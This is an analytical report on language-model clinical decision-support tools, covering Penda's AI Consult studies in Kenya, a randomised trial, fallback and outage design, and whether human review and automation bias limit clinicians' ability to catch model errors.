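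A passive signal can be enough to change what a clinician does. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer who saw him, thought he had a cold. A yellow signal flagged his raised heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time.

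### The same signals, shown and hidden

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda showed version 2 to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in shadow mode, the counterpart of a gate's silent mode, and stored the colours without showing them. Because the study compares the same system with its outputs shown and hidden, it is the most direct evidence from Penda on the effects of display.

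Penda and OpenAI report 39,849 visits in the study, but this seems to be a typing error. OpenAI's article gives 20,859 visits with the tool and 18,990 without. The paper's table gives 20,589 with the tool, for a total of 39,579, and only this total is consistent with the number of visits the researchers excluded.

A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, which began in March, they found that clinicians who could see the signals made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to one fewer visit with such an error in every 14.

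Showing the signals alone had achieved much less. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the model's last check of at least one part of the notes still produced a red signal. At the start, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts resolved hardly more of the problems than those who could not.

Penda then began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached the others every week. Managers told clinicians their own left-in-red rate and how they ranked against their peers. That rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 13% in the main period.

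The coaching probably explains some of the improvement, but it is unclear how much. Penda also made the tool faster and revised its prompts during the first month, so clinicians in the main period were using a better product. The confidence intervals for the reduction in treatment errors also overlap: −3% to 11% in the first month and 7% to 18% in the main period. It is clearer that unresolved red alerts fell than that the effect on errors grew.

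Rewarding clinicians for clearing alerts also carries a risk. A clinician can turn a red signal green by giving better treatment, but also by writing the note in a way that the model rates well. The doctors on the panel saw only the notes, which became longer with the tool, reaching about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 without it. GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of notes showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, considerably more than the doctors' ratings did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could have arisen because clinicians had adapted their notes to a language model.

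The doctors were not very consistent in judging whether a visit contained an error. Agreement between two doctors scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement of this kind would tend to hide a real effect rather than create one. A more serious reason for caution is that OpenAI funded the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis, and many of the other researchers worked for Penda.

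### What the colours meant

The study also compared the final colour with the doctors' judgement of the visit:

| Final signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours were informative for diagnosis and treatment but useless for the choice of tests, where errors were about equally common under all three. A clinician could not have known this, because the tick looked the same in every part of the record.

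The green row is the most worrying because the tick was supposed to mean "no concerns", yet the doctors found a treatment error in a third of the visits with a tick. The doctors were strict, and the paper's figures imply that they found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. Even so, anyone who took the tick as approval of the plan would often have been mistaken. A neutral message such as "check finished" might give the same reassurance that the software was working without appearing to approve the treatment, but Penda did not test this.

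Clinicians with access to the tool received 155,450 responses, or between seven and eight per visit. At the beginning, 45% of their visits had a red signal the first time the model checked some part of the notes. This fell to 35% by the end, while the rate in the hidden group stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians with access apparently learned to avoid some of the problems that caused alerts.

Alert fatigue persisted despite the design. Clinicians mentioned it in a survey, although all respondents (only 63% of those with access) said that the tool improved their care. One complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Another said that the treatment advice kept changing. Most clinicians left fewer visits in red as the study went on, but those who left the most began leaving more again towards the end.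 Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged from the tool. If so, average adoption rates would hide that the alerts had stopped working for some clinicians.

### Patient reports and two deaths

Eight days after the visit, Penda's staff called patients to ask how they felt, and more than 60% did not answer. Among those who did, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

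Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. Of those who had received medication the panel's doctors judged inappropriate, 7.9% later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they think they need. A tool that stops unnecessary antibiotics could therefore make some patients less satisfied while improving their care.

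Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the group with the tool and five about patients in the other group. Penda's review found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but it found three in which the tool failed to prevent harm because it did not suggest a safer course. One of these cases involved a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy.

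Two of the reports involved deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, whose clinician did not have the tool. The model ran in shadow mode and produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the software did not show them. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. The model again produced several red alerts, which recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Penda could not determine whether the clinician saw them. The infant died early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen and the software did not yet record whether anyone had acknowledged them.

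Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable if the clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. This is plausible, particularly for the infant, since the advice to give oxygen was specific and urgent. But red alerts occurred in nearly half of all visits, so one would have preceded many bad outcomes by chance. A reviewer who knows that the patient died will also find the right warning more obvious than a busy clinician would have.

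The infant's case is alarming for anyone assessing the software, even if the oxygen would not have saved the child. A test of the model would have counted the alerts as successes. But no one could tell from the log whether they had reached the clinician, much as the doctors in Spokane could not tell that their orders had gone into the unknown queue. An alert system should record when each alert appears on the screen and when someone acknowledges it, and this recording should be in place before the system is used with its first patient.

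### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports a randomised trial of whether patients do better when their clinician has version 2 of the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

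The tool improved the notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

The tool looks slightly worse in these raw numbers, with an odds ratio of 1.08, but better after adjustment, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one, and an odds ratio below 1 favours the tool.

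The likely reason is that the two groups of patients were spread unevenly over the clinics. Each officer usually sees many patients, and randomising officers does not guarantee equal numbers of patients in each group at every clinic. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at the clinics where most patients had the tool, the tool will look bad in the totals even if it helps everywhere. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

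| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 70 of 2,000 (3.5%) | 98 of 3,500 (2.8%) |
| Both | 100 of 5,000 (2.0%) | 110 of 5,000 (2.2%) |

In each clinic, the tool reduces failures by a fifth. The total is higher with the tool only because more of its patients attended clinic B, where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's statistical model allows for differences between clinics and between individual officers, so it avoids most of this distortion. Its estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each estimate was very imprecise.

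The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not show that the tool works. Its confidence interval includes 1, and the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. These are small shares of the total, but each group had only about 100 failures, so the missing patients' outcomes could have changed the result noticeably.

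The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic for a tool that gives advice. Bilal Mateen, a senior member of the research team, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. One reason, according to his colleague Alastair Denniston in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is that many primary care patients recover with little treatment, so even considerably better decisions may hardly change the outcome.

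The same problem limits the trial's evidence on harm. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94. The data are therefore consistent with either a large reduction or a near doubling in the odds of these events. In their discussion, they acknowledge that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety.

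### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red-alert outputs from the trial. It rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% unsafe and inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

A compulsory pop-up can ensure that the advice appears on the screen, but only one clinician in five followed all of it. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. This may be too harsh, since the reviewers had more time than the clinician and could not see the patient. Clinicians may also have had practical reasons for following only part of the advice, such as a test that the patient could not afford. Still, most of the advice was sound, so much of its potential benefit was probably lost.

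The review covered only red alerts, so it provides no evidence about errors in cases where the screen showed a green tick. An alert of either colour gives the clinician advice to disagree with, but when the model misses a problem, the clinician sees only a green tick and moves on.

### Comparing the two versions

Reviewers found harmful advice in 7.8% of version 1's responses and unsafe or inappropriate advice in 4.2% of version 2's red alerts, but these figures are not comparable, so they can't show whether the new display made the tool safer. Version 1 gave long consultations on cases for which clinicians had chosen to ask for help, and its figure includes failures to mention an important diagnosis. The red alerts in version 2 were short and concerned problems that the model had already noticed. Different panels also used different scales, and the prompt for version 2 contained local guidance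 that version 1 lacked.

The adoption figures have similar problems. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of the reviewed visits with version 1 and rejected 23.2% of the red alerts from version 2. But many visits with version 1 had no serious problem to correct, while every red alert was supposed to concern one. Also, by the time of the trial, some clinicians had months of experience with AI Consult, and Penda had learned how to train them.

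All three studies concern GPT-4o, but not one fixed configuration of it. OpenAI dates the version used in the 2025 quality-improvement study to August 2024, while the trial report names the May 2025 release, although the trial began in April.

The comparison of shown and hidden signals avoids most of these problems because both groups worked in the same clinics during the same weeks. It is fairly good evidence that displaying a model's output, together with coaching, can change what clinicians write and probably what they prescribe. It does not show which part of the display caused the change, because Penda never compared different displays, such as a pop-up and a bell, for the same problem. To find out, a hospital would have to keep the model, prompt and training the same and randomise only the display feature being tested.

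GPT-4o is now an old model, so its error rates are a poor guide to current products. Korom and colleagues point out that Penda could easily replace it, because the tool relies on a general model and a prompt. But the model also determines which problems trigger a red pop-up. A newer model might give better medical advice and still interrupt clinicians twice as often, or apply "critical" so narrowly that an infant with low oxygen gets a yellow bell. Penda would have to retest the colours, with clinicians using them, before relying on the new model.

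## Fallback: when there is no usable output

When a clinical tool has no usable output, the software has four options. It can fail closed, which means showing no output and telling staff what to do instead. It can fail open, which means releasing the output unchecked, for instance when the check has crashed but the model still works. It can also degrade to a simpler method, such as fixed rules, or switch to another model.

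The safest fallback depends on the tool. The table compares a tool that drafts consultation notes, a background checker that comments on a prescription only when it finds a problem, and a triage tool that ranks waiting patients by urgency.

| | Drafting tool | Background checker | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Blank note and a request to write it by hand | "Not checked" beside the prescription, or a hold until a pharmacist reviews it | No ranking; a nurse assesses everyone |
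| Fail open | Draft that no gate has checked | Warnings that no gate has checked | Unchecked ranking decides who waits |
| Degrade | Transcript without a note | Dose limits and allergy rules only | Keyword rules |
| Switch model | Another model's draft | Another model's warnings | Another model's ranking |

Failing closed suits the drafting tool. The doctor sees a blank page and knows how to fill it, although she may struggle if she was relying on the recording and took no notes. Failing open is riskier than it seems, because a doctor who believes a gate has checked the draft will probably read it less carefully. Degrading can be nearly harmless. In February 2026, for example, a fault in Microsoft's DAX/Dragon Copilot, which drafts notes from recorded consultations, could leave notes without their automatic styling, according to a vendor notice copied in IsDown's *DAX/Dragon Copilot incident*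 (2026).

A fallback is harder to design for the background checker, because users aren't expecting a warning and so won't notice if one is missing. If the checker stops, the prescription goes through as though it had passed, so prescribing as a whole fails open even though the checker failed closed. Holding every prescription would delay urgent treatment, so a hold makes sense only for a few very dangerous drugs and only if a pharmacist is available. Otherwise, dose limits and allergy rules are a reasonable substitute, provided the screen shows that only those checks ran.

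A nurse who gets no ranking from the triage tool can assess the patients herself, but if she gets a bad ranking, she may think she doesn't need to.

### KinyaMed's keyword fallback

*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a triage prototype in which a small language model sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, into critical, urgent and routine. An earlier build fell back on a keyword matcher whenever no model was available. In a test, the matcher recognised only a small minority of critical cases and sent most critical cases to the routine queue with a confident message. Bayizere removed it, reasoning that "nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged".

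The software now fails closed if no model is loaded, the model cannot classify the message, or the answer takes too long. It returns an error with an instruction for staff to triage by hand, and it records no symptoms, urgency, or queue entry.

Bayizere gives no exact error rates for the matcher because the script that produced them was never saved in the project's repository. The paper marks them "NOT REPRODUCIBLE" and reports only their direction. KinyaMed is also one person's project, no clinician has checked its urgency labels, and nobody has used it with patients. The project shows how a simple fallback can be worse than none, but not how often that happens.

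Under the new design, if nobody reads the error message, the patient is in no queue at all, much as with the lost orders in Spokane. Elsewhere, the paper places cases that the model declined to classify above urgent ones, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with creating no queue entry after an error. Where staff might overlook an error message, an entry marked "not assessed" near the top of the queue would be safer.

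The software also has to detect when a fallback is needed. Bayizere once loaded the model without its tokenizer, the component that splits text into units the model recognises. Every word became the same unknown symbol, yet the model kept returning answers with normal-looking probabilities. The software will not start a fallback for such a fault unless it checks the input as well as the output. Bayizere's testing tool now measures how many words the tokenizer fails to recognise.

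### What silence means

Penda added its green tick because clinicians could not tell whether a check had finished. In a tool that produces only warnings, an empty screen can mean that the checker found nothing, is still working or never started.

These cases carry very different risks. Suppose 5% of prescriptions are harmful and the checker performs like the gate in the earlier invented example, catching 80% of them. While the checker is working, about 1.1% of the prescriptions without a warning are harmful. During an outage, 5% are harmful, although the screen looks the same.

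Research on breast screening suggests that people treat the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study in which ten NHS readers examined 60 cases with and without prompts from image-analysis software. For cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. The study was small, deliberately included many software errors, and did not include a case where the software stopped working. Still, a reader sees the same unmarked image whether the software has missed a cancer or stopped working.

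The screen should show "not checked" until the checker confirms that it has finished, so that the warning stays in place if the checker crashes. Time stamps help doctors spot checks that are out of date. A doctor who reads "Checked 09:10, kidney result from 08:40" at noon can see that the check may predate a newer result or a change to the prescription.

Each item needs its own status, in addition to any status light for the whole service. IsDown's *AI Scribe* (2026) reproduces a notice from Healthie, a maker of clinical software, about a ten-day problem in which a small percentage of recorded sessions produced no note. A light for the whole service could have stayed green throughout.

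If "not checked" appears on 800 prescriptions in one morning, doctors will stop reading it, and interrupting them each time will also slow them down. One interruption at the start of an outage, followed by a small mark on each prescription, is probably a better compromise. A pharmacist can later use the marks to review the unchecked prescriptions, starting with the most dangerous drugs.

The wording of error messages also matters. On 27 April 2026, Accurx Scribe, a note-drafting tool for clinicians, was unavailable for 95 minutes. According to Accurx (2026), people opening the tool saw a loading symbol for up to 30 seconds and then an authentication error, which made it clear that nothing was recording. People already in a consultation could instead see a message about a slow internet connection. A doctor who believes that message may wait for the connection to improve when she should start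 writing the notes herself.

### When a backup model takes over

A router is software that sends each prompt to one of several models. If one model is down, the router can use another without the doctor noticing. Engineers have good reasons to want this. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 serious incidents in a service that runs language models and recommends more automation and "intelligent failover", which means moving work away from a failed component.

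A fallback can send the prompt to another computer that runs the same model with the same settings without changing the configuration. Switching to a different model creates a new configuration, which the safety evidence for the first model does not cover. The backup model may itself be much less safe, and the prompt, the parser and the gate's threshold may not suit it.

Suppose 3,000 clean tests have put the first model's harmful-output rate at no more than 0.1%, and an untested backup answers 0.5% of questions. The upper bound for all questions together is

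0.001 × 0.995 + 1 × 0.005 ≈ 0.6%,

six times the tested figure. For a patient whose question goes to the backup, the tests set no bound at all.

A hospital that wants a backup model should therefore test it as a separate configuration, with its own prompt and gate settings. The log should record which model answered, and the screen should also show this if the two models differ in ways that matter to the doctor. KinyaMed's service does not start if settings such as the input length or the order of the urgency labels conflict with those recorded for the model. A router could similarly reject any model that is not on a list of tested configurations, and fail closed when none is available.

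Even a tested backup may fail at the same time as the first model. *AIDA*, a registry of AI service outages (Wu, 2026), attributes 27% of the disruptions with a stated cause to cloud services that the model vendors depended on. That figure is uncertain because 95% of the vendors' reports gave no root cause, but it is a reason to check whether both models run in the same cloud.

### Ten a day, or 800 in a morning

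A supplier may promise that a checker will be available 99.5% of the time, which allows about 44 hours of outage a year. In a hypothetical group of clinics with 2,000 consultations a day, an average of ten a day would go unchecked. A pharmacist who needs five minutes for each could review them in under an hour.

Outages do not spread themselves out like this. If the clinics are open ten hours a day, they see 200 patients an hour:

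| How the 44 hours fall | Unchecked consultations a year | Most in one day |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, a few minutes each day | 3,650 | 10 |
| Eleven four-hour outages at random times | About 3,650 on average | 800 |
| Eleven four-hour outages in opening hours | 8,800 | 800 |

Reviewing 800 consultations would take the pharmacist 67 hours. Assuming one prescription per consultation and the error rates above, the checker would have caught 32 harmful prescriptions that morning.

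The last row is plausible because heavy use can cause an outage. Accurx traces its April failure to a change at Tandem Health, the company that powers Scribe. The change made a database need more memory, and the database ran out on Monday morning, when usage rose.

The same incident shows that the terms of a service contract may be a poor guide to clinical disruption. NHS England gives 99.9% availability as an example of what contracts for such tools might specify, which allows 43 minutes of outage over a 30-day month. Accurx reports 99.78% for April, and the single 95-minute outage accounts for all of the downtime. The company also says it met its own target of resolving serious incidents within four hours, but a tool could meet that target and still be unavailable for an entire morning clinic.

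Other recent outages of clinical language-model tools lasted longer. On 12 February 2026, an outage of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service stopped DAX/Dragon Copilot from processing notes. According to the status messages in Pingoru's *Nuance incident* (2026), the problem began at 13:30 UTC and processing of new consultations returned to normal at 22:12. Consultations recorded in between needed reprocessing, which was about 90% complete the next afternoon. On 11 February, Accurx Scribe users could not reliably save notes or retrieve patient details for about six hours, according to IsDown's *Scribe saving to records and pulling patient details errors* (2026). The next day, Scribe had errors generating notes for about five hours (IsDown, *Scribe Note Generation Errors*, 2026).

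A late note causes different problems from a missing one. On 4 September 2026, a fault at a transcription supplier delayed Scribe's notes for almost four hours. Accurx (2026) says it kept every recording and cleared the backlog. By then, a doctor might have written her own note, leaving two accounts of the same visit, or the patient's next clinician might have acted without a note.

All these notices come from the companies or from websites that copy their status messages, and none reports harm to a patient. They all concern note-drafting tools, whose failure is easy to see. An outage of a checker that runs in the background could go unreported because nobody noticed it.

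Wu's registry gives a rough idea of how common the underlying disruptions are. It lists 709 that lasted between one and 24 hours at 17 model vendors from January 2025 to October 2026, and these averaged about 3.6 hours. OpenAI's 175 disruptions add up to 887 hours, between 5% and 6% of the period. This total may overstate the downtime a hospital would have experienced, because the disruptions could overlap and the count includes coding tools and other services that a clinical product might never use. Still, the figures suggest that a manufacturer should measure the availability of the exact service it buys before promising 99.5%.

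### Paper, switch-off and restart

Paper procedures work only if staff can get the information they need to fill in the forms. In January 2026, hospitals in southern New Zealand lost access for most of a day to applications holding drug doses, test results and patient notes. The outage did not involve a language model. According to RNZ's *Public Service Association says southern hospitals experienced major IT outage* (2026), a union said clinicians had turned to paper and patients had faced delays. A printed dosing table is useful when the kidney assistant's model is down, but if the laboratory system is down too, the ward also needs the laboratory's telephone number.

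The hospital must also be able to switch the tool off when it is working badly. A tool that gives plausible but wrong doses produces no error message, so somebody has to decide to stop it. A written plan should name who can do this, including at night and on weekends, without first calling the manufacturer. It should specify which signs are enough to justify stopping the tool, how ward staff will be told, and what happens to drafts and orders already in progress. It must also cover each function separately, since a hospital may want to stop dose advice but keep summaries.

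A kidney assistant restarted too soon after an outage could return an old filtration rate as the newest, the failure that began this example. An employee told RNZ that at least one of the New Zealand applications was still not retrieving data correctly the day after the hospital authority had declared the problem solved. Results written on paper during an outage may also be missing from the database. Before switching the assistant back on, staff should enter the paper results and repeat the test with the fictitious patient.

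### Drills and loss of skill

A drill can show whether staff notice an outage and what they do next. The hospital could hide the checker's warnings on one ward for an hour and count how many prescriptions the doctors check by hand. Doing this with real patients is risky, so the checker should keep running while a pharmacist watches the hidden warnings and steps in when one is serious. Nobody was watching Penda's shadow mode when it produced red alerts about the young adult who later died.

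Drills would also help show whether clinicians lose skills that they leave to the software, a question on which there is very little evidence. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found only one study with direct evidence, on software that marks possible adenomas (growths that can become cancer) during colonoscopy. Nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted procedures in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have lost some skill or vigilance, but the patients may also have differed, because they were not randomly assigned.

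The study did not involve a language model, and Sánchez found no comparable measurement for one. *Beyond Time Saved*, which discusses AI-written notes, also relies on research about decision support and calls it "not directly transferable".

In other studies, people kept the benefits of AI assistance after losing access to it. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees who had practised suturing with visual guidance from AI still outperformed the control group when the guidance was off. Wu cites research in which customer-support agents kept their faster pace when their AI assistant went down. Neither group resembles a doctor who has stopped checking doses. The trainees used the software to learn a skill, while software that checks doses may remove the need to practise one. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes losing an existing skill from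 "never-skilling", in which a trainee never develops it. A hospital that tested only its senior staff would miss never-skilling.

Doctors' loss of skill may cause more harm while the checker is running than during outages. Suppose reliance on the checker doubles the doctors' own rate of harmful prescriptions from 5% to 10%, and they correct everything it flags. In a year with 730,000 prescriptions, the 3,650 that go unchecked during outages will contain about 180 additional errors. But the checker misses a fifth of errors when it is running, so about 7,300 additional ones will get through then. About 2% of prescriptions would be harmful with the checker, which is still better than 5% without it. But the rate would be 1% if the doctors had kept their skill, and the checker's availability record would not show this difference.

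## Human oversight as a safety control

When a wrong dose gets past earlier checks, the doctor is usually the last person who can stop it before it reaches the pharmacy. A manufacturer can therefore argue that its product is safe because a clinician reviews every output and will catch any errors. *From authoring to editing*, an article on how trainee doctors should use AI scribes, describes responsible use of such tools as resting on this assumption.

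"Review" can mean several things. A doctor may compare one output with the evidence before using it. A safety officer may supervise a stream of outputs by tracking how often the gate blocks them or clinicians correct them. This can reveal a rise in errors, but it is too slow to stop an individual wrong dose. Formal sign-off records who accepts responsibility. It takes one click, and the log entry is the same whether or not the doctor checked the dose.

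Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (intelligent user interfaces), similarly distinguish intervention from supervision. They object that many systems offer only a nominal approval step, in which the reviewer can see little of what the system is doing and has little power to intervene.

### The argument in five premises

A reviewer catches a harmful output only if she looks at it, can see the evidence against it, has time to compare the two, judges independently and can stop or correct it. The table below applies these conditions to three invented cases.

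One case is the kidney assistant with its overnight database. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) describes another, hypothetical case in which a pre-filled discharge summary lists a drug as continued when the doctors had stopped it. A rushed resident skims the summary and signs it, the family doctor keeps prescribing the drug, and the patient is readmitted to hospital. In the last case, a doctor in a busy clinic has 20 minutes to approve 40 drafted replies to patients.

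| The reviewer | Kidney assistant | Discharge summary | 40 drafted replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the output | Yes, because she asked for the dose | Skims it | Reads the first few properly |
| Can see the evidence | Sees only the old value of 92 | Would have to find the note about stopping the drug | Would have to open each patient's record |
| Has time | Perhaps, on a quiet ward | No | Has 30 seconds for each |
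| Judges independently | Has no dose of her own to compare | Starts from a fluent and mostly correct text | Expects a good draft because the last ten were good |
| Can act | Can change the order | Can edit the summary until it goes out | Can edit a reply, but has no time to rewrite many |

The chance of catching an error is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises hold. If each is 90%, the reviewer catches 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of harmful outputs. If any one is close to zero, so is the product, however high the others are. The kidney doctor will still see 92 even if she is careful, unhurried and free to change the order. She could open the laboratory results herself, but she was using the assistant to avoid that work.

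### What reviewers notice

*From authoring to editing* points out that published evaluations of AI scribes mostly measure time and workload. They don't show how well clinicians find errors in the notes, or whether they look for any.

Studies of note quality may not show whether physicians catch the errors in AI-generated notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors and possible harm. Such ratings include only the errors physicians noticed. The pilot also analysed how much of the notes' content physicians edited, but physicians may leave a note unedited because it is correct or because they did not read it.

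*One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in three AI scribes, cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians working without software found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes. The vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the reviewer was right every time, the clinicians overlooked about three in four of the faulty notes. The share they overlooked may be lower, because the reviewer probably raised some false alarms and the vendor had an interest in making it look good.

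*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. A doctor who catches obvious errors like these may well overestimate how many she catches overall, because other errors look normal, such as a stopped drug in a list of current ones.

Other errors are invisible to the reviewer. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. The scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into the notes, including eight and ten of the ten mistakes in interpreting what the patient had said. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language understands only the interpreter's version, so a note that repeats the interpreter's mistake will match her memory of the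 visit, and reading it more carefully won't reveal the error.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to work out an antibiotic dose by hand: one to find the newest kidney result and two to look up the guideline. Verifying a dose suggested by an AI assistant requires the same two steps, so the assistant saves her time only if she skips one of them.

The balance between time saved and time spent checking is better for letters, because a letter that takes ten minutes to write may take two to read. Summaries are quick to read but harder to check than they seem, because a doctor can find out what a summary omits only by going back to the record.

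In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to make checking easier by putting each section of a drafted report next to a chart of the patient's data. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports on how well patients kept to their treatment. They changed about 8% of the text and raised one minor safety concern. Yet they rated the time and effort saved at 4.8 out of 10, where 5 meant no improvement on writing the report by hand, which usually took at least 15 minutes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' responsibility for the reports, which made them check everything however good the drafts were. The study is very small, and it relied on this rating instead of timing the physicians' work.

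Larger studies of drafted replies to patients also found modest time savings. Researchers at New York University found that clinicians saved about 20 seconds, or 7%, per reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. An extra half-minute of checking per reply would cancel that saving. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. It reports that in live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use, and that measured time savings were inconsistent. An analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts could add editing work, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* (2026).

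These results are disappointing for productivity but mildly reassuring for safety, because clinicians who edit a draft have at least looked at it. Hospitals have more reason to worry about a tool that saves a lot of time on a task that is slow to verify.

Correcting an output can also introduce new errors. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some drafts directly, and revised others by telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors. A doctor who tells the kidney assistant to use the newest result therefore has to check both the new dose and whether anything else has changed.

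### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the doctor acts on wrong advice, for instance by ordering the standard dose. In an error of omission, the doctor fails to act because the software gave no warning, as the breast-screening readers may have done when the software left a cancer unmarked. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias, and the related habit of complacency, to how people divide their attention. If so, telling doctors to concentrate harder will have limited effect, because the software is meant to free their attention for other work.

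*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested this with a language model in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

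The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group also put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Half of the first group's cases contained an error, so if the other half were unaffected, the differences on the cases with errors were about twice the overall differences.

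Automation bias may not explain the whole difference. A physician who recognised and ignored the bad advice would still have lacked the correct advice that the other group received, and the trial had no group that worked without AI for comparison. Wrong advice still affected physicians after 20 hours of training, even when they were free not to look at it. The trial does not show whether the training reduced this effect, because every physician was trained.

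In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

The advice therefore did much more good than harm, but the result is less encouraging as a test of whether physicians catch the model's errors. Of the 48 decisions in which the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer in 17 (35%). These physicians had worked out their own answer before seeing the model's, which a doctor who starts from a pre-filled note has not done.

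Two studies of pathologists, neither involving a language model, suggest that the problem can be much smaller. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 of those, pathologists adopted its error and made their own diagnosis worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases, and pathologists were more inclined to keep their first judgement, even when the software was right.

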